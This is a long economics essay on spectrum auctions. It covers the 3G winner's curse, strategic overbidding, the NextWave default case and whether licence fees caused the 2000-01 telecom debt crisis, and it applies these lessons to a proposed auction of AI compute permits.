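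It is harder to say whether the winners made a mistake given what they knew. Most of the bidders who answered the National Audit Office's survey had expected much lower prices. Companies had been seeking funding of up to £2 billion per licence, but the cheapest licence sold for £4 billion. Bidders gained confidence from seeing their rivals still bidding, and the seven weeks of bidding gave them time to get more money approved.

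This could have been sensible learning from rivals, as in the oil example, if the rivals had information of their own. But if all 13 companies relied on the same analysts' reports and the same booming stock market, they shared the same errors. When every estimate is £5 billion too high, the average is too, and watching rivals only makes everyone more confident. Shared optimism seems likely here because the auction took place when telecom share prices were at an all-time peak. That timing was partly accidental. A legal dispute had delayed the sale, and the National Audit Office thinks the delay probably added billions of pounds to the total.

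At the time, outside investors did not seem to think the winners had overpaid. Binmore and Klemperer point out that Hutchison, the main owner of the entrant TIW, sold 35% of its holding in July 2000 at a price that valued TIW's £4.4 billion licence at about £6 billion. The buyers, KPN and the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo, knew the industry well.

Share prices offer a more systematic test. An event study compares the change in a company's share price with the change in the wider market on the day news arrives. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the estimated effect of the news is −3%. For a company worth £50 billion, that is a loss of £1.5 billion. Cable, Henley and Holland (2002) applied this method to the British auction in *Pot of gold or winner's curse?* and found one-day gains and losses among both winning and losing bidders,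 but no lasting fall for the winners as a group.

Mackley (2008), in *European 3G auctions*, compared countries that had awarded their licences in different ways. If auction winners suffered a winner's curse, companies that got licences through beauty contests should have enjoyed a "winner's bounty". Mackley found at least short-term evidence of a winner's curse. In the later thesis, Mackley compares Germany's auction with Sweden's beauty contest and concludes that some of the German winners suffered one.

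Event studies have two weaknesses here. Prices rose gradually over weeks of open bidding, so the news did not all arrive on one day. More importantly, the method can only show whether a company paid more than investors thought the licence was worth, and investors in early 2000 were as optimistic as the bidders. The evidence that particular winners blundered is therefore weak for Britain, though somewhat stronger for Germany. The evidence that nearly everyone was too optimistic about 3G is much stronger, and no auction design could have corrected that optimism.

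### Bidding to match a rival

Some bids are hard to explain as estimates of value. Börgers and Dustmann examined the British auction round by round in *Strange Bids* (2005). A company with fixed private values should always bid on the licence that offers it the best deal at current prices. Several companies departed far from this rule. Some seemed to change their minds dramatically during the auction about how much more a large licence was worth than a small one, and Börgers and Dustmann found no compelling explanation.

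The bidding of British Telecom (BT) was the main puzzle. In the early rounds, its bids kept the price of the large licence B a roughly fixed sum above the price of the small licences, but later they kept it about 50% above. Klemperer (2002), in *Some Observations on the British and German 3G Telecom Auctions*, notes that analysts valued licence B in two ways. Some thought it was worth a fixed sum more than a small licence, because extra spectrum saves on masts. Others thought it was worth 50% more, because it had 50% more of the useful spectrum. Klemperer suggests that BT privately took the first view, believed that Vodafone took the second, and bid up licence B to make Vodafone pay more.

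BT said afterwards that it had deliberately bid up the price of Vodafone's licence. It may have wanted to leave Vodafone with less money for later auctions, and to avoid its own managers looking as if they had struck a worse deal. Vodafone paid £5.96 billion and BT £4.03 billion, which was almost the same price per megahertz. If Vodafone had given up, BT would have been left with a licence that cost hundreds of millions of pounds more than BT thought it was worth.

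The late rounds of the German auction involved much more money. The sale could have ended at 55% of the British price per head, with two blocks for each of the six remaining companies, but the two largest operators, Deutsche Telekom's T-Mobil and Vodafone's Mannesmann, kept bidding for a third block. When they gave up, at 94% of the British price, the total had risen from about €30 billion to about €51 billion, and each company still got two blocks.

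Ending the auction at 55% of the British price would have required all six companies to settle for two blocks each. By about round 136, when the price had reached 70% of the British level, the other four had stopped bidding for three blocks, so the two large operators could have ended the auction by themselves. Each winner's bill rose by about €2.2 billion after that, close to the $2 billion that Ausubel and colleagues estimated Deutsche Telekom lost by continuing.

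A company might still have a good reason to raise the price, because driving out a weaker rival would free up blocks and leave one fewer competitor. Suppose winning a third block this way is worth €4.5 billion to T-Mobil and the price is €2.5 billion, for a gain of €2 billion. Raising the price by €100 million adds €200 million to the cost of the two blocks T-Mobil would get anyway, so the increase is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of driving a rival out.

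Most observers thought this chance was small at 55% of the British price and much larger near 100%. Telefónica, one of the six, had left the British auction at 94% of its final price. France Télécom, which owned much of MobilCom, had backed the last company to leave. So if T-Mobil and Mannesmann cared only about profit, they should have stopped early or, once the price was near the British level, kept going. Instead, they kept bidding when the chance seemed small and stopped when it seemed much larger.

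Klemperer's explanation is that neither large operator wanted to be the one that stopped bidding, because managers cared about their results relative to each other, or at least feared that the other side did. If one had stopped at €2.5 billion a block and the other had then driven out a weaker company at about that price, both would probably have ended up with three blocks. The operator that kept bidding would have paid about €7.5 billion for its three. The one that stopped would have bought its third block in a follow-up auction, at perhaps €4 billion, and paid €9 billion in total.

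At €4.2 billion a block, the operator that kept bidding would have paid €12.6 billion for three blocks, more than the €12.4 billion that the one that stopped would have paid. T-Mobil stopped bidding, and Mannesmann immediately did the same.

This explanation fits the bids well, but the direct evidence of the managers' motives is anecdotal. Klemperer also mentions the complicated rules, limited information about other companies' bids, and mistrust between T-Mobil and Mannesmann. T-Mobil may have missed Mannesmann's early hints that both should settle for two blocks.

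AI labs watch one another at least as closely as phone companies did. If permits were identical and everyone paid the same price, a lab that raised a rival's bill would also raise its own, but a small lab's bill would rise by less than a large rival's. If the small lab wants 50,000 permits and the rival wants 500,000, raising the price by $100 per permit costs the small lab $5 million and the rival $50 million. The small lab would push up the price by bidding for more permits than it needed and cutting back later, at the risk of having to buy the extra permits if the auction ended first.

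### What all the labs would be guessing at

Compute permits would also have both private and common value. Consider a permit to run one chip for a year. For lab i it is worth roughly

p × qᵢ − c

where p is the price of a unit of AI output, qᵢ is the number of units the lab gets from the chip, and c is the cost of the chip and its electricity.

The price p is the main common part. It depends on next year's demand for AI, which matters to every lab but is unknown to all of them. The output qᵢ is private, because a lab with better algorithms can serve more users or train a better model on the same chip, and each lab knows its own algorithms far better than its rivals do. The cost c is similar for every lab, apart from differences in electricity contracts and chip deals.

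Small errors in predicting the unit price p matter a great deal, as errors in predicting future revenue did for 3G licences. Suppose bidders expect a unit to sell for $10, and a chip costs $20,000 a year. Lab A gets 3,000 units a year from the chip, so a permit is worth $10,000 to it. Lab B gets 2,700 units, so its permit is worth $7,000. If the price turns out to be $9, these values fall to $7,000 and $4,300. A price 10% lower than expected therefore reduces the value of a permit by roughly a third.

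Allowing labs to trade permits would make the common part larger. Even a lab with poor algorithms might pay $8,000 for a permit if it expected to resell it for $9,000. Its bid would then depend on its guess about what other labs would pay later.

A uniform price offers some protection against overpaying, because the most optimistic lab doesn't have to pay its own highest bid, but that lab would still buy too many permits. Labs could also learn from each other, because each knows something about future demand from its own orders and unreleased models. Publishing total demand at each price would share some of this information without showing who was bidding.

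Having few rivals in an auction can also be a warning. Mackley cites a study of American offshore oil leases in which bidders usually allowed for the winner's curse, but not enough when they had few rivals, apparently because they thought a small field was safer. The field may have been small because other companies had looked at the lease and decided it was not worth bidding on. If several labs withdrew from a compute auction, the remaining bidders should find out why before assuming they could get a bargain. The others might have formed a partnership, or they might have concluded that demand was about to fall.

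### When most forecasts are too low

The recent record of AI forecasts is a reason to doubt that companies in a boom will pay too much, even after the experience of 3G. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everybody had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

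Revenue is the most relevant measure for a bidder. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Forecasts underestimated capabilities by even more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

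If labs shared this kind of pessimism, the winner's curse could disappear. In the four-company example, the highest estimate averages £2.4 billion above the true value. If shared pessimism also lowers all four estimates by £3 billion, the highest averages £9.4 billion for something worth £10 billion, and the winner gets a bargain at the treasury's expense.

However, a lab's leaders would decide its bids, and they were the only group in Todd's comparison that tended to be slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in other respects. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was 65%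 of the forecast pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

Better AI wouldn't necessarily make a permit more valuable either. If every lab's models improve at once, competition could pass most of the benefit to customers. A cap would limit this by holding down total supply, but a lab would still have to guess how much customers would pay.

So a government can't safely assume that bids will be too high or too low. But it can reduce how much bidders have to guess by selling permits for shorter periods.

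### One year or twenty

The British licences sold in 2000 ran until the end of 2021, so bidders had to guess at two decades of demand for services that did not yet exist. A lab buying a one-year permit would have to guess at demand for only the following year.

Suppose a lab expects the annual profit from a permit to grow by 10% a year, but it grows by only 5%. The lab discounts future profit at 10% a year. If this year's profit is $1,000, the lab values a one-year permit at $1,000 and a twenty-year permit at $20,000. With the correct growth rate, the permits are worth about $950 and $12,700. The lab therefore overvalues the one-year permit by 5% and the twenty-year permit by 57%. It would overvalue a five-year permit, which perhaps matches the working life of a chip, by about 15%.

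AI forecasts are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers predictions made about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for most other tests were also fairly close, though one for cybersecurity was 20 percentage points too low. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September 2026. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were different people, but a few extra months made a large difference.

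Short permits also let labs correct their mistakes. A lab that overpays for a one-year permit can bid less the next year. If all the labs underbid, the treasury loses revenue for one year instead of twenty. A government that sold twenty-year permits in early 2025, at prices based on typical forecasts from that time, might now regret it.

But some of the risk would move elsewhere. A lab that builds a data centre expects to use it for years, and with one-year permits it wouldn't know what running the chips would cost after the first year. If permit prices jumped, it might have to leave expensive chips idle. A government could reduce this problem by selling some permits several years in advance, though bidders for those would again have to guess further ahead. Short permits also wouldn't stop managers from bidding to match a rival, and would give them a new chance to do it at every sale.

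## What happens when a winner cannot pay?

Unlike the companies that wrote off their 3G licences, most of the large winners in a 1996 US auction of mobile phone licences never finished paying. The government spent years in court trying to take licences back.

### NextWave and the C block

In 1993, Congress worried that auctions would favour wealthy companies, so it told the FCC to consider letting small ones pay in instalments. The FCC divided the frequencies for a new mobile service into six blocks, A to F, and let only small businesses and a few other favoured groups bid for blocks C and F. These winners could pay over ten years, the full term of the licence (Rogovin and Citron, *Lessons From The NextWave Saga*, 2005). The FCC relied on a rule that a licence would cancel automatically if the company missed its payments, instead of on detailed credit checks.

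Winning bids in the C block auction totaled $10.2 billion. *High Bids and Broke Winners* (Zheng 2001) reports that the price per person was almost three times the price in the A and B blocks, and that the FCC lent the money at a below-market rate tied to the yield on government bonds.

The cheap loan explains part of the gap, even for a company that intended to pay. For a start-up that could borrow elsewhere only at 15% a year, a $100 million bid with 10% down and the rest due after ten years, at 6.5% interest in the meantime, costs the equivalent of about $62 million in cash. The start-up could therefore bid 1.6 times as much as in a cash sale. Some of the rest may be explained by the possibility of not paying, and by weak competition in the earlier sale, where Pacific Telephone had scared off rivals in Los Angeles.

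The biggest winner was NextWave, a company founded in 1995 to bid for these licences. It won 63 of them for $4.74 billion, nearly half the total. It put down 10% and signed notes for the rest, according to the Department of Justice's *NextWave Personal Communications Inc. v. FCC*.

*FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, the Department of Justice's main brief to the Supreme Court, describes much of what followed. In 1997, NextWave's parent company and other winners told the FCC that they could not raise money at the prices they had bid. The FCC suspended payments and later let companies hand back licences to have debt cancelled. But it refused to let anyone keep a licence for less than the full bid, since that would have been unfair to companies that had dropped out at lower prices. NextWave filed for bankruptcy on 8 June 1998, its deadline for choosing an option. Pocket Communications,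 General Wireless and Airadigm also went bankrupt.

NextWave then asked the bankruptcy court to cut its bill, arguing that the licences had lost most of their value by the time it signed the notes. The court agreed, valued the licences at just over $1 billion and let NextWave keep them for that amount. An appeals court in New York reversed the decision in 1999. It reasoned that the FCC had used the bids as a test of which company was likely to make the best use of the spectrum, and that a company unable to pay its bid had not passed.

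NextWave now offered to pay off its whole debt at once. The FCC refused because, under its rules, the licences had been cancelled automatically when NextWave missed the last payment date in October 1998. The agency then auctioned the same spectrum again, and this time the winning bids totalled $15.85 billion.

The government never collected that money. In June 2001, an appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC had broken section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code, which forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence "solely because" it has not paid a debt that the bankruptcy could wipe out. The Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one on 27 January 2003 (UPI, 2003). The FCC had argued that it was acting as a regulator, not a lender, but Justice Scalia replied that its motive was irrelevant because the missed payment had triggered the cancellation. The opinion described selling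 licences on credit and then cancelling them as "nothing more than a policy preference" (quoted in eWeek).

Justice Breyer, who dissented, pointed out that a private company selling goods on credit can repossess them from a buyer who doesn't pay. Under the ruling, a company could promise to pay for a public asset, go bankrupt, avoid the debt and keep the asset. Justice Stevens was less worried because the FCC still had a claim on the licences as security, so it would eventually get its money if NextWave found new financing.

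The FCC and NextWave settled in April 2004. NextWave gave up at least 90% of its spectrum, counting licences it had already sold to the phone company Cingular. Rogovin and Citron, both former FCC lawyers, put the government's cash recovery at about $1.68 billion, including the original deposit. The FCC also got back spectrum it could resell.

Delay was the more serious harm. Congress had adopted auctions partly to get licences into use quickly, but most of NextWave's spectrum lay idle for about seven years, nearly six of them while the company was in bankruptcy. NextWave received its licences in January 1997, and the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Hears Arguments in NextWave Licensing Case* described them as still unused in October 2002.

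### Bidding without a deposit in Australia

Australia had already shown how badly a sale can go when bidders have almost nothing at stake. In 1993 it invited sealed bids for two satellite television licences. The Independent reported that people expected bids of A$60–90 million. Two unknown Sydney companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, won with bids of A$212 million and A$177 million, beating a consortium that included Rupert Murdoch and Kerry Packer. Building the service would cost about A$500 million more, according to the South China Morning Post's *Showdown over scandal satellite TV licences*.

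The communications department had waived its usual 5% deposit (Milliken, 1993, *Inquiry into Australian TV fiasco*). Bidders paid an A$500 registration fee, and winners had a month to find the money. The usual deposit on Hi Vision's bid would have been A$10.6 million.

Both companies had apparently submitted several bids, so the lack of a deposit gave them an advantage. A company might bid 200, 180, 160 and 140 when its strongest rival bids 130. It wins at 200 and defaults. The next bid in line is its own 180, so it defaults again, and continues until it reaches 140, which it pays. It has found out roughly what its rival would pay and pays only slightly more. The Australian winners defaulted on one bid after another at no cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993) reports that the government responded by requiring a 5% deposit from later bidders.

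### Why weak firms bid the most

Suppose a right will turn out to be worth either 100 or 20, with equal probability, and nobody will know which until after the auction. Its average value is 60. A well-funded company has to pay whatever it bids, so it stops bidding at 60.

A company with little money puts down 10% of its bid, b, and can walk away from the rest. If the right is worth 100, it pays in full and gains 100 − b. If the right is worth 20, it defaults and loses only its deposit. It breaks even when

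0.5(100 − b) = 0.5(0.1b)

so it can bid up to about 91. It outbids the well-funded company because somebody else bears most of the loss if things go badly. It would win even if the well-funded company could make 10 more from the right in either case, since that company would still stop at 70.

On average, the government gains nothing by selling to the weaker company, even though the price is 31 higher. Half the time it collects the full 91. The other half, it keeps a deposit of 9 and gets back a right worth 20. The average is 60, which is what the well-funded company would have paid. This assumes that the government gets the right back at once and can sell it for its full value. If the bankrupt company holds on to the right and pays nothing more, the average falls to 50.

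Zheng analyses a sealed-bid auction in which each company has a different amount of cash, m. The right is worth v, but there is a probability θ that it turns out to be worthless. A company that bids more than its cash borrows the difference at a cost of r per dollar, and one that defaults loses all its cash. The expected profit from winning with a bid of b is

(1 − θ)[v − b − r(b − m)] − θm

An extra dollar of cash saves a company r, the interest rate, if the right turns out to be valuable, but the company loses that dollar if the right turns out to be worthless, which has probability θ. A company with more cash therefore bids less whenever r is below θ/(1 − θ), which is 25% when θ is 20%. Below that rate, the poorest company wins, pays more than the right is worth on average, and is the most likely to go bankrupt. The richest company wins when the interest rate is higher.

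Some subsidised lending can therefore be good for the seller. As long as the interest rate stays above the cut-off, cheaper loans let poorer companies bid more, richer ones have to raise their bids too, and a rich company still wins. In this model, the FCC's mistake was to lend too cheaply, and a smaller subsidy might have raised more money. Zheng (2009), in *The Default-Prone U.S. Toxic Asset Auction Plan*, applied similar reasoning to the Treasury's plan to lend to buyers of banks' bad assets, and predicted that moderately poor bidders would outbid rich ones, then default if the assets proved worthless.

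Zheng devised the 2001 model to explain the C block, so its good fit isn't independent evidence. Many C block winners may have sincerely believed their overly optimistic forecasts. But NextWave's behaviour after the sale looks a lot like the weak company's in the example. It asked to pay about a fifth of its bid when the licences seemed to have lost most of their value, and it offered to pay in full not long before other companies bid $15.85 billion for them. Whatever NextWave intended in 1996, its down payment gave it something close to an option on the licences.

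### Deposits, cash and the advantage of being rich

Zheng cites a result by Keith Waehrer that lower deposits make bidders more aggressive. In the example above, a deposit of share d lets the weak company bid up to 100/(1 + d):

| Deposit | Highest bid by the weak company |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 10% | 91 |
| 25% | 80 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 67% | 60 |

A deposit of 5% or 10% deters bidders who never meant to pay, but it hardly changes the bids of a company that hopes to pay and might not be able to. The deposit would have to be two-thirds of the price to remove that company's advantage over other bidders, and at that level the government might as well require full payment upfront.

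The FCC came to much the same conclusion. *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, reports that the agency stopped offering instalments in 1997. Australia also tightened its procedures. Its licence rules included a guarantee and a deposit (Australian Government, 1994), and its auction rules covered what to do with a defaulting winner's lots (Australian Government, 2001).

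Automatic return of the right is hard to arrange. NextWave's licences had a clause requiring it, and the clause failed. A government can avoid the problem by issuing the right only after it has the money. Otherwise it could ask the legislature for an explicit exception to bankruptcy law, which the Supreme Court indicated would have been enough. Rogovin and Citron also mention reviewing each licensee periodically on several grounds, such as its finances and its use of the spectrum. A cancellation would then not be "solely" for an unpaid debt, though a court might reject that argument if only companies in arrears ever failed the review.

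Strict terms do favour rich companies, as Congress feared. If a start-up could make 80 from a right but can raise only 30, a rich company that values the right at 50 gets it for 30. In theory, investors should lend the start-up the rest, but Viswanathan's *Financing Auction Bids* finds that competitive lending usually doesn't fully solve the problem, because bidders know things about their own prospects and cash that affect who should win.

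McAfee and colleagues prefer giving small bidders a price discount to reserving part of the sale for them. With a 25% discount, a start-up that bids 80 pays 60. If it has to pay at once, the discount doesn't give it an option to walk away, but it still has to raise the 60.

For compute, short permits would help more than loans or discounts. Suppose a lab wants to run 20,000 chips, and permits cost $10,000 per chip a year. Five-year permits for all of them would cost $1 billion up front, while monthly permits would cost about $17 million at a time. The lab would in effect pay by instalments, but it would never owe the government anything. If it ran out of money in March, it wouldn't get permits for April. However, it would bear the risk of prices rising from month to month, which it could have avoided by buying five-year permits with a loan.

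### Labs that depend on investors

With generous credit, labs funded by investors could outbid Google and Meta, the reverse of what people usually worry about in a compute auction. Google has large profits from advertising, so it would have to honour its bids even if permits turned out to be worth very little. A lab funded by investors could bid on the assumption that AI demand will boom, and go bankrupt if it doesn't. Several such labs bidding against each other could push the price well above what permits are worth on average.

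Labs that bought permits would also tend to default together, because a fall in demand for AI would both cut the value of their permits and make investors reluctant to give them more money. The government would therefore get permits back when their prices were low. In March 1999, the FCC raised only about $400 million when it re-auctioned licences that C block winners had returned.

A rich company can limit its losses from a default, just as a poor one can, by bidding through a subsidiary with no other assets. Zheng's model leaves this out, but a government auctioning compute allowances would have to deal with it. If the government allowed any payment after the award, it should make parent companies guarantee their subsidiaries' bids.

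### What a court could do with a compute permit

If a lab bought long permits on credit under current American law and then went bankrupt, the government could well be in the FCC's position. The lab could keep its permits while it reorganised, and the government would have to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. WilmerHale's *Finality in the Struggle Between NextWave and the FCC* (2003) treats the ruling as a straightforward application of section 525, which is not specific to radio.

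A court would have more reason to protect a bankrupt AI lab than courts had to protect NextWave, which had no working network when it went bankrupt. A lab might have millions of users, and its permits would be worth much more to creditors if the service kept running. If the lab closed, the creditors would want to sell any unexpired permits, and the highest offer might come from the largest surviving rival. The permits would need to include, from the start, a government right to approve such transfers.

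The regulator could still enforce other conditions. Justice Stevens noted that a regulator may cancel a bankrupt company's licence for breaking rules unrelated to the debt. A lab that evaded inspections or ran more chips than its permits allowed could therefore lose them even in bankruptcy. Short permit terms offer further protection. NextWave's case took almost six years from bankruptcy to settlement, and a one-year permit would expire long before that.

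Some permits may go unused during a long court case. As with unsold permits, that might please a regulator who thinks the country is using too much compute. If a bankrupt lab held 200,000 of 2 million permits and stopped running its chips, national use would fall to 90% of the cap.

Leaving a bankrupt lab's 200,000 chips idle would be an expensive way to reduce compute. If other labs would pay $10,000 a year above cost to run each chip, the country would lose about $2 billion a year in value. The cut would also fall on whichever lab happened to fail, which might be one doing medical research or one with unusually good safeguards. A regulator who wants 10% less compute can sell 10% fewer permits and let the labs decide which uses to give up. That cut would last as long as the regulator wanted, whereas the bankrupt lab's chips could start running again as soon as a judge approved a sale.

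## Did licence fees cause the telecom debt crisis of 2000–2001?

Unlike NextWave, the winners of the European 3G auctions paid for their licences, but mostly with borrowed money. By 2002 several of Europe's largest phone companies were selling businesses to repay their debts, and the French state was preparing to rescue France Télécom. Many people blamed the auctions. If they were right, auctioning compute allowances might leave AI labs short of money for chips and research.

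### What the phone companies borrowed for

The European Commission's *The Introduction of Third Generation Mobile Communications in the European Union* (2001) put the total cost of licences at more than €130 billion. By then, operators had invested about €70 billion in all their second-generation networks. The Commission expected that building and marketing 3G might cost at least as much again as the licences.

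So many companies needed money at once that borrowing became more expensive. Rating agencies cut several operators' credit ratings, and lenders then charged them higher interest. The operators' share prices also fell, which made it harder to raise money by selling new shares.

The European Commission's *Towards the Full Roll-Out of Third Generation Mobile Communications* (2002) gave a lower figure of €110 billion for licences. The French fee cut, which saved two companies almost €9 billion, explains part of the difference. The second paper attributed the debts to acquisitions as well as licences, and called 3G licensing "only one among several factors".

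The balance sheets of three of the largest borrowers support this. The figures are rounded, and the licence column includes licences that subsidiaries bought.

| Company | Period | Debt before | Debt after | 3G licences | Licences as share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | March 2000 – March 2001 | £8.7 billion | £27.9 billion | £9.5 billion | 49% |
| France Télécom | End of 1999 – end of 2000 | €14.6 billion | €61 billion | €7 billion | 15% |
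| Deutsche Telekom | End of 1999 – end of 2000 | €42 billion | €60 billion | €15 billion | 83% |

Together, the licences equal about two-fifths of the new debt. The proportion for each company depends a lot on when it made its acquisitions. France Télécom's main purchase was the British operator Orange, for around £25 billion, partly in its own shares. Deutsche Telekom had bought the British operator One2One in 1999, just before the period in the table, and paid for the American operator VoiceStream mostly with new shares in 2001. KPN, the Dutch operator, ended 2000 with about €22 billion of debt. Licences had cost it and its German subsidiary, E-Plus, about €9 billion, and buying E-Plus accounted for much of the rest.

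If every government had given the licences away, France Télécom would still have owed about €54 billion, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. BT's debt would have more than doubled instead of tripling.

The companies had planned to repay much of this debt by selling shares in their mobile businesses, but the plan stopped working when the stock market fell. France Télécom floated Orange in February 2001 for less than it had hoped, and Deutsche Telekom kept postponing the sale of shares in its own mobile business.

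BT raised £5.9 billion from its shareholders in 2001 and sold its telephone directories business and its stakes in Japanese and Spanish operators. That November it separated its mobile arm as a new company, mmO2, and gave the shares to BT shareholders. By March 2002 BT's debt had halved. KPN sold €5 billion of new shares. Deutsche Telekom sold property and stopped paying a dividend.

France Télécom came closest to disaster. By the summer of 2002 its credit rating was one step above junk, the grade at which many investors refuse to lend. The state, which owned just over half the company, offered it a €9 billion loan that December, and the company raised €15 billion from shareholders the next year.

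A company that has to pay £9.5 billion for licences is in a weaker position when its other investments go wrong, so Klemperer goes too far when he writes that there is "absolutely no foundation" for blaming the auctions for the industry's problems.

But the fees alone were probably not enough to cause a crisis. Vodafone's British and German licences cost more than BT's, yet Vodafone needed no rescue, largely because it had paid for its biggest acquisitions in shares. American telecom companies also collapsed, including WorldCom in 2002, although the United States had not held a 3G auction. The same optimism about mobile internet and data traffic had pushed up the prices of licences, rival operators and the companies' own shares, and these prices all fell together.

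### Late networks and unused licences

In June 2002 the European Union still had no commercial 3G service, and the only 3G networks nearby were small trials on the Isle of Man and in Monaco. Operators had less money to build with, and some were sharing networks to save on construction. One would expect this if the fees had delayed 3G.

The Commission's second paper also describes delays that had little to do with money. Handsets that could switch between the old networks and the new ones were not yet on sale. Early equipment dropped calls and ran down batteries. Local authorities were slow to approve masts because residents worried about radiation.

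Spain and Portugal held beauty contests with fairly low licence prices, but still had to postpone their deadlines for building networks. Sweden also held a beauty contest with fairly low prices, and Finland gave its licences away. Operators in both countries met early deadlines by setting up minimal networks for experiments. Britain had the highest fees per head in Europe, yet Hutchison, an entrant, opened a 3G network there in March 2003, among the first on the continent.

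Japan is the best case for the other side. It gave licences away and had a 3G service in Tokyo by October 2001, although even that launch was five months late. The service had about 106,000 paying customers by the end of April 2002.

Germany had the most expensive failures. Two of the six auction winners, MobilCom and the Telefónica–Sonera venture, each paid about €8.4 billion but never opened a 3G network. They got no refund, and Germany sold the frequencies again in 2010.

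MobilCom depended on its part-owner, France Télécom, which withdrew its support in 2002. A smaller licence fee would have left both with more money. But six networks were probably too many for Germany once expectations had fallen, and the two companies gave up because they no longer expected enough revenue to cover the remaining cost of building and running a network.

The German case suggests that a high price does not force the buyer to use the licence, although some people argue that it does. A company that has already lost €8.4 billion on the licence has no reason to lose another €5 billion on a network that won't pay for itself.

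### Does a fee raise prices after the company has paid it?

The standard defence of auctions relies on the same reasoning. A cost is sunk if a company can't get it back whatever it does next, and a sensible company ignores sunk costs when it sets prices.

Suppose a phone company has a cost of €10 a month per customer. At a price of €30 it would have 10 million customers and make €200 million a month. At €40 it would have 6 million and make €180 million. It therefore charges €30. If it then has to spread a licence fee over its accounts at €50 million a month, it makes €150 million at the lower price and €130 million at the higher one, so €30 is still the better choice. In general, profit is

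(p − c) × Q(p) − F

where p is the price, c is the cost per customer, Q(p) is the number of customers at that price, and F is the fee. Since F doesn't change with p, the price that gives the most profit is the same with any fee.

High licence fees can accompany high call prices without causing them, since, as Noam pointed out, companies bid more when they expect little competition.

*Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?* (Offerman and Potters, 2006) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants played companies that needed a licence to enter a simulated market, where they chose their prices. Some groups bid for the licences, while in others the experimenters assigned them at random, either free or for a fee. The random assignment mattered because an auction could raise prices by selecting the people most inclined to charge a lot, even if the fee itself had no effect.

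Average prices were significantly higher after an auction when several companies shared the market, but did not differ significantly when there was only one seller.

The 2000 version of the paper, *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Affect Consumers Prices?*, attributed the effect mainly to mark-up pricing, in which people add the fee to their other costs and put a margin on top. But a monopolist could use the same rule, and the monopolists in the experiment did not raise their prices much. The published version offers the more convincing explanation that a fee makes people take bigger risks in the hope of a higher profit.

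Suppose two companies sell the same thing. A low price brings in 10 for certain. A high price brings in 20 if the rival also charges a high price, and only 2 if it doesn't. A company that cares about its average profit should choose the high price whenever it thinks the chance of the rival doing so is above 44%. A fee of 12 doesn't change that calculation, but it means the company loses 2 if it charges the low price and can make a profit only by charging the high one. Someone who hates losing money may well take that gamble, and if both companies do, prices end up as high as if the two had agreed on them.

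The size of this effect may not carry over to real markets, since phone companies have finance departments and the participants were playing for small sums. But the result does show that real people don't always ignore sunk costs, even though a sensible company would.

Labs under a binding cap would have less room to raise prices like this. If they are already using every permit, total AI output is roughly fixed. A lab that charged more than the market price would lose customers and leave permits idle.

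### Companies that can't borrow any more

The sunk-cost argument also assumes that a company can always find money for a good investment. Suppose it would like to invest I, has W in cash, can borrow at most B, and pays a fee of F. It will actually invest

min(I, W + B − F)

If a company wants to build a €5 billion network and can raise €12 billion, it has €8 billion left after paying €4 billion for a licence, and it builds the full network. If it can raise only €7 billion, it has €3 billion left, and it has to shrink the network by €2 billion or delay it. The fee is a sunk cost in both cases, but in the second the company can't replace the money it spent.

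A licence fee can also do harm before a company runs out of money, because borrowing to pay the fee can raise the company's interest rates. A network extension that returns 9% a year is worth building with money borrowed at 7% but not at 10%. Some of BT's bonds had a clause that automatically raised the interest rate if agencies cut the company's credit rating.

There is good evidence from the oil industry that companies do behave like this. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, looked at oil companies that also owned other businesses, such as chemicals plants or shops. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, the companies cut investment in these too, though the prospects of those businesses had not necessarily changed.

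New entrants were the most exposed to this problem because they had to make large payments before they could earn anything from mobile service. The European Commission warned in 2001 that the fees would weigh most heavily on entrants without networks or customers, and a year later it found that these companies were having particular trouble raising funds.

Studies that compare whole countries mostly don't find that licence fees reduce investment. Cambini and Garelli (2017, *Spectrum Fees and Market Performance*) found no significant effect of fees on investment in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014. *The Impact of Spectrum Prices on Consumers* (GSMA, 2019) links high prices to slower networks and poorer coverage, but the GSMA is the trade association of the mobile operators, who pay the fees, so its finding deserves more suspicion.

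The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A national average can hide a few companies that are short of credit, and no borrowing between 2005 and 2014 resembled that of 2000. The sunk-cost argument probably holds for companies with plenty of cash but not for those near their borrowing limit.

### The American C-band sale

The largest test since then came in early 2021, when the FCC sold C-band frequencies for 5G. Winning bids totalled about $81 billion, including about $45 billion from Verizon and $23 billion from AT&T.

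Verizon's debt rose from about $129 billion at the end of 2020 to $151 billion a year later, but it didn't cut back on its network. Its capital spending rose from about $18 billion in 2020 to $23 billion in 2022. It began using the new frequencies in January 2022, after a short delay while airlines and regulators argued about interference with aircraft instruments. Spending fell back to about $19 billion in 2023, as Verizon had said it would once the first stage was complete.

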